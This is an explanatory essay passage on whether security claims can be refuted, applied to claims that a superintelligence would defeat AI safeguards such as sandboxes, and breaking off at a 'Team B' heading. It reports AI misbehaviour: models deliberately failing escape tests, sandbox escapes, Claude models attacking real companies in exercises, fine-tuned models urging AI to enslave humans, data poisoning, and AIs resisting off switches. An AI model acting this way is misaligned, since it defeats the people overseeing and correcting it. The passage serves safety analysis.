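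Winning exercises does not show whether real attackers will stay within the design basis threat. A plant could defeat every team of the assumed size and still lose to one twice as large. Only intelligence about actual groups can indicate whether they might exceed the assumed threat, and there may be none about a group that has stayed hidden.

### Attack, repair and attack again

Cryptographers have an advantage over plant owners because they can invite anyone to attack their designs. In 2017, NIST accepted 69 candidates for its post-quantum standards and published their designs. One called SIKE survived almost five years of scrutiny. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour, using a single core of an ordinary processor. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure, and NIST dropped it.

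Public attempts also give some idea of how much effort an attack takes. In 2020 a team used many machines to factor a 250-digit RSA number, a task that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Results like this help cryptographers decide how long a key should be, although attackers may have better methods that they haven't published. In the 1970s, IBM's designers and the NSA knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers that outside researchers didn't describe until well over a decade later.

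Böhme recommends the same cycle for software. Engineers should look for a successful attack, repair both the system and the method that failed to catch the flaw, then look for the next one. In one hacking contest, Manfred Paul alone broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, and their makers fixed the flaws. Böhme thinks people must assume that any sufficiently large program still has flaws. This claim is open to Herley's complaint that no observation could refute it, but each successful attack is a definite event that other people can repeat.

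The cycle protects users only if they act on its results. Many kept using MD5, a method of fingerprinting files, long after researchers had publicly broken it. Engineers planned from the start for the possibility that SIKE would fail. When Google and Cloudflare tried it on live internet traffic in 2019, they always paired it with a conventional method, so anyone who recorded that traffic still has to break the conventional method to read it.

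## Why a claim of insecurity cannot be refuted

Castryck and Decru's attack proved that SIKE was insecure. If they had failed, SIKE's users would have learned only that two more people could not break it. Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break shows a system is insecure but no observation shows that a system is secure, so nobody can refute a statement of the form "without this measure, you are insecure", even if it is false.

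### Herley's three claims

Suppose someone needs a password for a bank account, and let Y be the set of passwords that no thief will ever guess. Herley makes three claims about sets like Y:

1. **No observation can refute a prediction that has no deadline.** "Someone will guess this six-letter password" becomes true if a thief guesses it, but no number of quiet years makes it false. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and a critic could still have told him to wait. People can therefore discover that a password is outside Y, but never that it is inside. Herley calls such a set untestable.
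2. **No observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary.** Let X be the set of passwords with at least eight characters, including letters, digits and symbols. "Only passwords like these are secure" means that every member of Y is also in X. To refute it, someone would have to find a simpler password that no thief will ever guess, and nobody can know that they have found one.
3. **No observation can refute someone who turns a sufficient measure into a necessary one.** Suppose random passwords of more than 40 characters are always secure. If somebody then announces that *only* such passwords are secure, a critic again needs a shorter password that no thief will ever guess.

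Unlike a claim of insecurity, the claim that a measure is enough can be refuted by one successful attack. In the table, "X ⊂ Y" means that everything in X is also in Y.

| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "A password of this kind is enough." | X ⊂ Y | One password of this kind that a thief guesses |
| "Without a password of this kind, you are insecure." | Y ⊂ X | A simpler password that no thief will ever guess, which nobody can identify |

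The argument works only if there is no deadline. Herley thinks adding one would defeat the purpose, because people want their protection to last. But many things need protection only for a limited time. If a customer closes an account after ten years and no thief has guessed its simple password, that one case refutes the claim that thieves guess every simple password within ten years.

Herley's fifteen quiet years cannot refute the claim that someone will guess his password, but they are some evidence against a high yearly risk.

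Mathematical proof does not remove the asymmetry, because a security proof starts from assumptions about the attacker. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, give the example of a designer who assumes that thieves can steal a file of scrambled passwords but cannot make more than 10¹⁴ guesses. A successful attack may reveal that thieves can make more guesses, but nothing will reveal that they cannot steal the file, since they may not have tried yet. Designers use assumptions about what attackers *cannot* do to show that a defence is enough, but to show that it is necessary, they need assumptions about what attackers *can* do, which no observation can refute.

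### Other definitions of security

An engineer might try to avoid the problem by calling a system secure if it meets a list of goals, such as resisting every known attack. Anyone can check whether it does. But when an attacker gets in by a route the list doesn't cover, the engineer adds a goal to cover it, which shows that the real aim was to keep attackers out. The attack shows that the original goals were not enough, but nothing could show that any of them was unnecessary.

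Another approach, used in worst-case claims, is to call a system insecure if an attack *can* succeed, whether or not one ever will. But we can observe only that no attack has worked so far, not that one is impossible, so the set of systems that attackers cannot defeat is as untestable as Y. Herley adds that "if you don't do this, an attack can succeed" is empty, because it means only that whatever the measure does not prevent remains possible.

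Theory can sometimes do what observation cannot. Physicists' calculations, for example, gave strong reasons to think that no bomb could ignite the air.

A more modest approach is to claim only that a measure *improves* security. Researchers can compare people who use the measure with people who don't, and if the users suffer fewer thefts, they have established the claim. If there is no difference, a supporter of the measure still has three possible explanations:

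- The measure may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may have an easier method for now. Thieves who can guess passwords have little reason to look over people's shoulders, but they might start if guessing became harder.
- The attack may be rare. Suppose it strikes one user in a million each year and the measure halves the risk. Researchers who followed a million people in each group for a year would expect one victim without the measure and, on average, half a victim with it.

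Each explanation is sometimes correct. But if a supporter can always fall back on one of them, no result could refute the claim.

### How rules pile up

Every new attack, real or imagined, gives people a reason to add a measure, but no observation shows that an old measure was unnecessary. Herley therefore expects measures to accumulate, including useless ones. The advice to put digits and symbols in passwords dates from 1978 and was based on the assumption that it would push people towards random-looking passwords. Herley and van Oorschot found few attempts to check this assumption over the next three decades. Later studies showed that the advice had not worked as intended.

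In his 2016 blog post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Herley's argument mostly true. He wrote that it is easier to demand that airline passengers take off their shoes than to argue that they needn't. But he thought people could still compare what different measures cost and achieve, even if doing so often relies more on judgment than on science.

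People can drop a security measure without refuting the claim that it is necessary. One of Herley's readers gave the example of repairs for flaws that let worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, into companies' computers. Companies used to rush these repairs out, but moved them to their regular schedule when worms became rarer. Nobody had proved that the rush was unnecessary, but it was no longer worthwhile. Herley agreed that costs and results deserve more attention, but warned that progress is hard if people can dismiss any lack of benefit with the words "given a sufficiently motivated attacker".

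Herley also argues that people cannot systematically rank measures that rest on untestable claims. For example, if the advice not to write passwords down and the advice to change them regularly depend on different assumptions about thieves, people can compare them only by guessing which assumption is more plausible. Iulia Ion and colleagues surveyed 231 security experts, who disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

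A set of rules can even become impossible to follow. A random password protects an account against guessing, and using a different password for each account stops a thief who steals one from using it elsewhere. If both rules are necessary, people must follow both for every account. Herley (2016), in slides titled *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, calculated how much they would have to memorise:

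effort = N × log₂S + log₂(N!)

N is the number of accounts and S is the number of equally likely passwords for each. The answer is in bits, where one bit is the information in a coin toss. A 40-bit password is one of about a trillion possibilities, so 100 of them take 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. There are 100! ways to match 100 passwords to 100 accounts, so remembering which password belongs to which account takes another log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. The total is about 4,525 bits, about as much as memorising the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

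The extra 525 bits are debatable, because someone who learned the passwords in alphabetical order of account would not need them. But even 4,000 bits are far more than most people could memorise, and another common rule forbids writing passwords down.

Each rule is only one way to stop one kind of attack, so it is a mistake to treat it as necessary. There may be no arrangement that satisfies every rule at once. *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* (Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) instead treats the user's effort as a loss, alongside the losses from theft.

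### Herley's repair

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Uneventful voyages cannot refute "Lifeboats make ships safer", but "If a ship sinks far from land, more passengers survive when it carries lifeboats" would be false if lifeboats made no difference to the death rate in such wrecks. A supporter could not dismiss that result by saying that lifeboats are a backup, because the claim is now about ships that sink.

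The same method works for passwords. Suppose thieves steal a file of scrambled passwords and can make 10¹⁴ guesses at each one. There are only about 2 × 10¹¹ possible passwords of eight lowercase letters, so the thieves will find all of those in the file. There are about 10¹⁷ of twelve letters, so the thieves will find about one in a thousand if people chose them at random. Someone who recommends longer passwords for this reason can predict that people with twelve-letter passwords will lose far fewer accounts after such a theft. The prediction is wrong if both groups lose accounts equally often.

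The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whenever a measure makes no difference, its supporter can reply that the attackers were not motivated enough. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley advised more simply that people try to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong.

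A repaired claim covers less than the original. The prediction about twelve-letter passwords does not apply to a thief who records what people type, because a long password does not protect against that.

### Rewriting the circumvention claim

No observation can refute the claim that a superintelligence would defeat safeguard S. A single escape would prove it, but even if a superintelligence existed, it could behave well for any length of time without disproving the claim. The meaning of "superintelligence" can also be as flexible as that of "sufficiently motivated attacker". The claim that no safeguard will work unless people fully understand how the AI thinks is a claim of necessity, like the claim about eight-character passwords.

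Herley's argument also limits what the proposer of S can show, since no observation could establish that S would hold. A defender of the circumvention claim can therefore make the weaker claim that nobody has shown S to be enough, which does not imply that S would fail.

To make the original claim testable, its defender could name a capability, a setting and a time limit. Suppose S is a sandbox, which is software that confines a program to one part of a computer. With invented numbers, the claim might become:

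"An AI that solves at least half of a fixed set of 200 hacking exercises is placed inside sandbox S, on a computer connected only to a dummy machine, and told to copy a file to that machine. It will succeed within 30 days in at least 5 of 20 attempts."

Each change removes a way of explaining away a failed prediction.

| Original wording | Replacement | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| "A superintelligence" | An AI that solves at least half of the exercises | "That AI was not intelligent enough." |
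| "Defeat" | Copy a file to the dummy machine | "It got out, but nobody noticed." |
| No setting | Sandbox S, with one connection | "It would have escaped from a different computer." |
| No time limit | 30 days for each of 20 attempts | "It has not escaped yet." |

The defender is wrong if fewer than five attempts succeed. Engineers can also run the same AI without the sandbox, which is the kind of comparison Herley recommends. If it copies the file in 18 of 20 attempts without S but only 2 of 20 with it, S makes a large difference under these conditions. If it succeeds 18 times either way, they have a reason to stop using S, which they could never get from the original wording. They can test a rival sandbox the same way and rank the two.

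The test would still have weaknesses. An AI with a 5% chance of escaping on each attempt would have about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The AI might also fail on purpose. And testers would have to check that the computer was connected only to the dummy machine, since a configuration mistake left the internet connection open in the exercises where Claude models attacked real companies.

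The original speaker would object that this is a different claim. The warning was about an AI far more capable than any that people can test, which might find a route nobody has imagined. The rewritten claim could be false and the original still true, just as a system can meet every goal on an engineer's list and still fail. The objection is fair, so engineers should not treat a good result for S as an answer to the original warning.

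But the speaker still has to explain why a superintelligence would succeed. If the reason is that sandboxes fail more often as AIs get better at hacking, the speaker can predict that escapes from S will become more common as AIs' scores on the exercises rise. If scores rose over five generations of AIs and no AI escaped, that reason would look much weaker, although a superintelligence might still defeat S. The speaker could reply that the behaviour of weak AIs is no evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but then could not cite present AIs' misbehaviour as evidence.

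### Replies to Herley

Herley and van Oorschot surveyed security research and found that people often defend security measures with unfalsifiable claims instead of evidence that the measures work. They accept that many of these measures are sensible, but reject the argument that security cannot meet ordinary scientific standards because attackers are intelligent. According to that argument, attackers adapt to better defences, whereas storms do not adapt to better bridges. They reply that medical researchers also face opponents that change, because germs evolve, and that people in unscientific fields often claim their field is unique.

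The comparison with germs is incomplete because germs, unlike adversaries, do not plan. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes scientists as choosing hypotheses that are easy to test, and deceivers as choosing stories that are hard to test. This is a reason to design tests that a deceiver cannot control rather than to give up on testing.

In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Spring, Moore and Pym argue that the whole debate relies on an outdated picture of science. They associate the emphasis on falsification with logical empiricism, a movement from interwar Vienna that tried to connect observations to general statements by strict logic. In 1962 the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists instead work from shared examples of successful research. Spring and colleagues object to Herley and van Oorschot's view that refuting evidence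 is always definitive, because that view assumes every scientific claim is a precise logical statement. Biologists and sociologists often explain how a mechanism works, and an exception to such an explanation may show only where it stops applying.

On this view, researchers should combine many kinds of evidence, and password researchers already do. In one study, interviewees thought good passwords were important but found it hard to say why. Another study measured how often people reuse passwords by examining hundreds of thousands of leaked ones. A third tested a password-strength meter, which led people to choose better passwords in the laboratory but had no noticeable effect in a field test on a less valuable account. Spring wrote on the blog Bentham's Gaze that the usual complaints about security research amount to saying that it is not physics.

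The field test is the kind of evidence Herley wants, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Spring and colleagues also agree that researchers should state their claims explicitly. Their criticism does not defeat Herley's main argument, because he takes no position on whether falsifiability separates science from non-science. If no observation could count against a claim, interviews and case studies cannot count against it either.

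Their most useful addition is the emphasis on mechanisms. People had good reason to carry lifeboats before anyone compared death rates, because they knew lifeboats float. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI would escape from the sandbox S could describe a kind of flaw common in such sandboxes, and others could look for it in S.

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, also emphasises refutation but treats it as a way to improve the defence. He draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that even mathematical theorems develop as people find counterexamples and revise their ideas. Böhme would have engineers apply his cycle of attack and repair to proofs as well as software, revising a proof's assumptions after each successful attack on the real system. After the Spectre attack, for example, the makers of seL4 would add a requirement about timing to their proof.

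Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net and argues that some fish will slip through any net. He sees this as a reason to keep looking for holes, not to dismiss a particular net.

A company can also learn roughly how hard its system is to break by offering a reward to anyone who finds a way in. If it offers $1 million and nobody claims the money, Böhme would treat this as an "economic guarantee" that breaking in is worth at least that much. The guarantee is imperfect because people who find a flaw may have better offers. Brokers have been offering $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete method of breaking into a phone, and one announced a price of $20 million. An unclaimed reward also reflects what today's attackers can do, and a future AI may be able to do much more.

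Böhme's method works only if people survive each counterexample and find out about it. Engineers can meet both conditions for sandbox S by testing it with AIs too weak to do lasting harm, but they cannot meet them for a one-shot risk.

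## Whether security reasoning fits an adversary not yet built

Security engineers assume the worst because people attack their systems. No superintelligence exists yet, so it is not obvious that AI developers should reason the same way. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that people who assume the worst about AI do so for several reasons and often mix them up. He wrote the post after noticing that he had mixed them up himself.

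### Reasons for assuming the worst

Some of these reasons are claims about the world, which evidence can count against. Others are ways of choosing what to work on.

| Reason | What kind of reason it is | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is searching for a way to beat you. | A claim about the world | Evidence that nothing is searching, or that there is nothing harmful it could find |
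| Most of the possibilities are bad. | A claim about the world | Evidence that many of them are good |
| You want a solution that works in general. | A working method | Proof that no solution can meet such a strict standard |
| Your work matters most if things are worse than you expect. | A choice of where to work, based on a forecast | A forecast that things will probably go badly anyway |
| Many small failures add up. | A claim about the total risk, and a reason to fix even unlikely faults | Evidence that the total is small |

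Yudkowsky illustrates how a deliberate search can find rare failures in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A program accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one. Similarly, the rarity of disastrous actions among all those an AI could take offers little reassurance if a hostile AI is choosing the action.

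When no adversary is searching for the bad possibilities, their share of all possibilities matters a great deal. If half the AIs that a training process could produce are safe, and the process favours neither kind, the developers have an even chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris concludes that blocking nine of ten escape routes achieves little against a hostile AI that will look for the tenth, but that making hostile AIs ten times rarer among the possible results of training cuts the risk of getting one by a factor of ten.

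A researcher who wants a general solution can assume the worst without believing it. For example, they might design a training method assuming that nobody can read an AI's inner workings, because a method that works in that case should also work if someone can. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper for the same reason. Showing that the assumption is unlikely does not refute this approach, but assuming the worst about everything can leave a problem with no solution.

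The argument about where work matters most depends on some simple mathematics. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped curve as progress on alignment catches up with the difficulty of the problem. On the standard version of that curve, a little extra progress raises *p* at a rate proportional to:

p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at either extreme. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore concentrate on cases somewhat worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it almost certain should concentrate on cases better than they expect.

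Shlegeris imagines a terrorist joining the people who label an AI's training data and poisoning the data. He does not think this is likely, but he suspects 100 other stories are just as plausible. If 100 independent failures each had a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. At 0.01% each, it would be about 1%. Someone who argues that many unlikely failures add up to a large danger needs estimates of these probabilities, but a developer who can easily fix one of the failures may not need to know the total.

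Mary Phuong, who made suggestions on the post, proposed reducing the list to two questions: when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should focus their efforts on the cases where things do. Only the answer to the first question requires evidence that things will go badly.

A claim that a future adversary will circumvent a safeguard is a forecast, so it needs evidence that this will happen. Confusion arises when one person lists possible dangers as a working method and another reads the list as a forecast. In the discussion of *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, someone defended MIRI's researchers by saying they had been explicit about using security thinking to look for everything that could go wrong. That is a fair defence of a list of possible failures, but it does not justify the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the title is a forecast.

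### Whether training fights back

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI disaster at about 5%, argued in 2023 that computer security is so hard because attackers adapt to defences, and that alignment has no such adversary. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, and it does not search for holes in the developers' methods. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work, but a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will not become less reliable just because developers use it.

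Pope accepted that users who try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules are adversaries, and that a seriously misaligned AI would be one too. But Pope argued that an AI nobody has built cannot sabotage the research meant to prevent it. Pope also thought security was a terrible model for raising children, and imagined a parenting book on how to provably ensure that children have exactly the goals their parents intend.

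He added that machine learning is unusually forgiving. Developers can double the size of a model and it will usually still work, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel tanks could make the rocket explode. A reader of *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, a post that repeated this argument, replied that the argument confuses what an AI can do with what it aims at, and that a rocket won't reach the Moon if someone doubles the thrust used to steer it.

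One of Pope's readers agreed that gradient descent is neutral, but pointed out that developers choose the training data and the rule for scoring the model's answers, which largely determine whether the resulting AI is an adversary. The reader expected most such choices to produce one. On this view, developers need security habits when they make these choices, before there is an adversary to defend against. Pope was more optimistic, partly because training on large amounts of text had already made models much better at generalising from limited instructions in the way people intended.

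Both agreed that a hostile AI would call for security thinking once it existed, and that training itself is not hostile. They disagreed about how many possible training set-ups would produce one. In Shlegeris's terms, this is a dispute about whether most of the possibilities are bad, so evidence can help settle it.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took a position between them in the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He thought developers would need very low failure rates, because a chance failure in training could become an adversary that resists correction. But he did not think they would face an adversary while trying to achieve those rates.

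If 100 independently trained AIs each have a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, each AI would need about a 99.99% chance of being safe. Pope's 99% could therefore be far too low if a single hostile AI is enough to cause disaster. It might be adequate if 99 safe AIs could contain a hostile one, although AIs that share a training method may share its faults. Shah said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump in AI ability.

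*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares an AI to prisoners who do office work. If guards start watching office block 17, the work there will improve, but any prisoners who were digging a tunnel there can move to block 18. Similarly, a tool that reveals part of an AI's reasoning may make the AI more useful without making it safe. The comparison fits an AI that already wants to escape, but it gives no reason to think that training will produce one.

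### Measuring how often training goes wrong

The share of bad set-ups depends on which set-ups people count. Most random scoring rules would produce an AI that could do nothing useful or dangerous, so the share that matters is the one among set-ups developers might use to build a capable AI. Developers choose those partly by what worked before.

Some experiments bear indirectly on whether security reasoning fits an adversary not yet built. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on one narrow task, writing insecure computer code. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers on unrelated topics were misaligned, up from 0%, and included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. In another experiment the paper describes, making as little as 1% of the training examples bad cut a model's honest behaviour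 by more than 20%. This is worrying because developers cannot check every training example.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on 12 openly available models, with two runs for each. Only two models became broadly misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one. This somewhat favours Pope, since even deliberately bad training data often failed to make a model behave badly more widely.

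But the two models that went wrong both times were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Two things predicted the problem. Models that behaved better at the start tended to get worse by more, and so did larger models. Measuring the share on small models might therefore underestimate it for large ones. These experiments also measure open misbehaviour, such as saying that humans should be slaves, rather than planning against people while waiting for a good moment to act.

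Pessimists also appeal to evolution. In the discussion of *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky's article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, a critic found it reasonable to assume that an AI built to pursue a goal might pursue it extremely well. The critic found it much more speculative to assume that using gradient descent for anything impressive might produce a malicious superintelligence. A defender answered that natural selection is also a simple process of trial and improvement, and that it produced humans, who do not share its "goal" of spreading their genes.

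Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from the comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped the genes that control how a brain learns, but each person then learns from their own surroundings. People like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, not because they are misapplying something learned in an ancient environment. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts an AI's learned behaviour directly. Even if the comparison is sound, it is only one case, and nobody can estimate a proportion from one case.

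Researchers could get better evidence by training many models in realistic but different ways, counting how many acquired hostile aims, and repeating the experiment as models became more capable. The results would support Pope if the share with hostile aims stayed near zero, and his reader if it rose with capability. The researchers would need a test that a model could not pass by hiding its aims, so their results would be most reliable for models too weak to hide much.

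### Avoiding the contest

In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky compares AI safety with computer security, but he argues against relying on stronger defenses to contain a superintelligence. He distinguishes security that keeps out a little brother, security that keeps out major governments, and security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants, and he considers the last unobtainable. If someone asked a security professional for an operating system that would stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, Yudkowsky thinks the right answer would be "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

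Yudkowsky's advice is to avoid creating a superintelligent opponent. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a design rule that an AI and its operators should never come into conflict. If an AI has an off switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, not how to guard it. They can still add defenses as a fallback, just as nuclear power plants have containment shells even though they are designed so that the core won't melt down.

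Yudkowsky thinks good security engineers already work this way. In the MIRI dialogue, an anxious programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. Hiding more keys helps little, because an attacker who can read the whole disk will probably find them all. A better programmer scrambles each password in a way that nobody can easily reverse and stores only the result, so the system doesn't depend on keeping the file hidden.

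He applies the same idea to an AI that improves itself overnight. Its developers could bet that it will improve too slowly to become dangerous before morning. Or they could make it pause after a fixed amount of improvement until a person approves, which would be safer whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond. More generally, he argues that developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it succeeds. For example, developers who lock up an AI that is looking for a way out are running such a search and betting that it will fail.

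Pope's objection largely does not apply to this version of the comparison, because this version does not treat gradient descent as an enemy. Pope also wants methods that avoid creating hostile AIs, but he expects them to be much easier to find than Yudkowsky does.

Off switches show why following the principle could be hard. An AI that has to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone switches it off. If its designers make it value having an off switch, it will want nobody to press the switch. If they also make it value people being able to press the switch whenever they want to, it has a reason to stop them wanting to. If they make it value shutting down when someone presses the switch, it may first build a second machine to fetch the coffee. Arbital calls following the principle in general a major open problem.

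Yudkowsky's claim that security against a superintelligence is unobtainable is itself a sweeping circumvention claim, and the support he gives is weaker than the claim. He first says it is *possible* that no defence would work if the intelligence gap were like that between a mouse and a human. A few lines later, he calls such security unobtainable. His design advice does not need the stronger statement, because developers already have good reason not to rely solely on a defence that nobody can show would work.

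However, a team that follows this advice and spends years removing unlikely faults has less time to remove likely ones, and may fail because of them.

### When to demand a working attack

In computer security, a researcher who argues that a product has a flaw customarily gets no credit until they demonstrate a working attack, at least on a toy program. Critics of AI warnings would like to borrow this custom. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer lc, discusses it. POC stands for "proof of concept", a working demonstration of an attack, and GTFO is a rude way to tell someone to leave.

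lc thinks the custom corrects several biases. People remember warnings that came true and forget those that did not, and security researchers can earn more when threats look serious. It is also easy to invent an attack that sounds convincing but fails because of some detail that the defenders thought about. lc compares such researchers to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning attacks that are not really there.

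lc illustrates this with a partygoer who warns the author of a 1980s network program that attackers could exploit the way it uses memory. The two agree on a defence against the attack they imagine. Years later, a different attack takes down most of the internet. In a second version of the story, the programmer demands a working attack. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, discovers that the original idea was flawed, and comes back with an attack that lets them choose a better defence. A more advanced attack eventually gets through anyway.

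Demanding a demonstration helped the programmer learn what to defend against, though some of the improvement may have come from spending eight weeks on the problem. The demand did not reveal whether there was a danger, because the partygoer was right in both versions that the program was unsafe.

A commenter on *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI* used the security custom of demonstrating flaws to argue that nobody has good reason to believe in an AI danger without an example of it. Another commenter replied that it depends on who is making the claim. If Alice tells Bob that his software has a particular flaw, Bob can fairly ask her to demonstrate it. If Bob says he is 99.99999% sure that his software has no serious flaw, Alice can doubt him without finding one, because people often make such claims and turn out to be wrong. This commenter thought the post was more like the second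 claim, since it had put the chance of getting a friendly AI at 99.99999% or more. The post's writer later said they had removed the nines.

That figure allows only a one in ten million chance of failure. Suppose a reader sees a 1% chance that the writer's argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the reader should put the risk at one in ten thousand or more, and doesn't have to describe any particular disaster to do so. But this does not make disaster likely. Another commenter objected equally to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, because there are too many unknowns to justify such confidence in either direction.

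The doubter's case is stronger in software, where even the richest companies have to keep repairing flaws. Given that history, engineers do not always wait for a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. Mozilla's developers, for example, treated some Firefox crashes as security flaws because they presumed that someone could exploit them with enough effort. Similar faults had led to many real attacks. There is no comparable history of people declaring superintelligences safe and then being proved wrong, but waiting for one would mean building several dangerous superintelligences first.

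These distinctions help in judging claims that an AI would circumvent its safeguards. If someone says that a superintelligence would escape from a sandbox by persuading a guard to release it, critics can reasonably ask to see a present AI persuade a guard in a harmless trial. Someone who only doubts that the sandbox is certain to hold need not demonstrate an escape. Someone who claims that a superintelligence would defeat every safeguard identifies no flaw to demonstrate, but the claim is as sweeping as a promise of perfect safety, so they should support it with a strong argument. Herley's method of naming definite conditions would turn the claim into one that people could ask to see demonstrated.

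One commenter on lc's post did not want anyone to produce a proof of concept for a misaligned superintelligence. The commenter suggested a gentler rule for future technologies, that people should either show a proof of concept or admit that they're unsure.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Large numbers of people attack popular software, so someone will probably find even an obscure flaw. An AI's training faces no such crowd, though an occasional saboteur might plant bad data. This difference strongly supports Pope on the design of training methods. It matters much less once a capable hostile AI exists, because the AI could copy itself thousands of times and have each copy look for a different weakness.

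A more serious problem for circumvention claims is that nobody has said what the adversary cannot do. Cryptographers and nuclear regulators both assume limits on what an attacker can do, because no design works against an opponent that can do anything.

Anyone who defends the circumvention claim by saying that no defence could stop a superintelligence is making a forecast, and needs separate evidence about how capable the adversary will be. The success of cryptography does not support that forecast, because cryptographers often defeat the attackers they assume.

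There are also far fewer past failures to study. Users have often tricked chatbots into breaking their rules, and Claude models have broken into real computers during tests. These cases are good evidence that present safeguards are unreliable, but none involved an AI far more intelligent than the people guarding it. No safeguard has yet failed or held against such an AI, so the lack of cases is no more reassuring than alarming. This difference will shrink as AIs become more capable and people see which safeguards hold.

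Finally, AI developers build the possible adversary themselves. Unlike a bank guarding against robbers, they can choose an AI's training, test copies of it, study its inner workings, go back to an earlier version, or decide not to build it. These advantages make it misleading to treat a new AI as an enemy from the start. But developers also face a danger that a bank doesn't, because if they misunderstand training, they could create a hostile AI and then rely on the same misunderstanding when they test it.

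## Threat claims acted on without a test, and how they turned out

Developers have no past contest with a superintelligence to learn from, but governments and companies have often acted against other threats that nobody had observed. Sometimes the threat did not exist, and sometimes it was real but the people who had been warned were slow to respond.

### Japanese Americans in 1942

On 14 February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the US commander on the West Coast, asked for the power to remove everyone of Japanese descent from the region. According to the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians' *Personal Justice Denied*, he wrote that more than 112,000 "potential enemies" were at large there, and cited unspecified "indications" that they were ready to act together. He called the fact that no sabotage had yet occurred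 "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would.

Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later chief justice of the United States, made the same argument a week later. In remarks reprinted as *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942), he called the absence of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and predicted that saboteurs would strike on a chosen date, as the attackers of Pearl Harbor had. Yudkowsky used Warren as an example of counting every result as confirmation.

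The argument is partly right, because patient saboteurs would have waited. Ten quiet weeks in California were only weak evidence of loyalty. Pearl Harbor was a much stronger test, since saboteurs in Hawaii had no reason to keep waiting once the bombs were falling. The FBI's chief agent there testified that nobody had committed sabotage during the raid. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence informally for President Roosevelt, concluded, "An attack is the proof of the pudding." The National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, an online chapter of the commission's report, also says that Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, thought about 3,500 people of Japanese descent in the whole country might act as spies or saboteurs. He believed investigators could identify them one by one.

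Other officials had checked some of the army's specific fears, including its belief that spies were radioing Japanese ships. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored all broadcasts, had no active cases of enemy aliens with transmitters, according to the National Archives' copy of the chapter. Its staff found that the army and navy were reporting each other's signals as Japanese. DeWitt ignored this and told the secretary of war in February that spies were in regular contact with submarines.

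Roosevelt signed the order on 19 February. The army removed about 120,000 people without reviewing their cases individually, and held many of them behind barbed wire for years. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress created in 1980, found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American or a resident Japanese alien on the West Coast. It estimated the lost income and property at $810 million to $2 billion in 1983 dollars, according to the 1997 edition of *Personal Justice Denied*. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded each survivor $20,000.

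In Hawaii, much closer to the fighting than the West Coast, the authorities detained fewer than 2,000 of about 158,000 people of Japanese descent, and no sabotage followed. This suggests that the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast was not what prevented sabotage there.

### Team B

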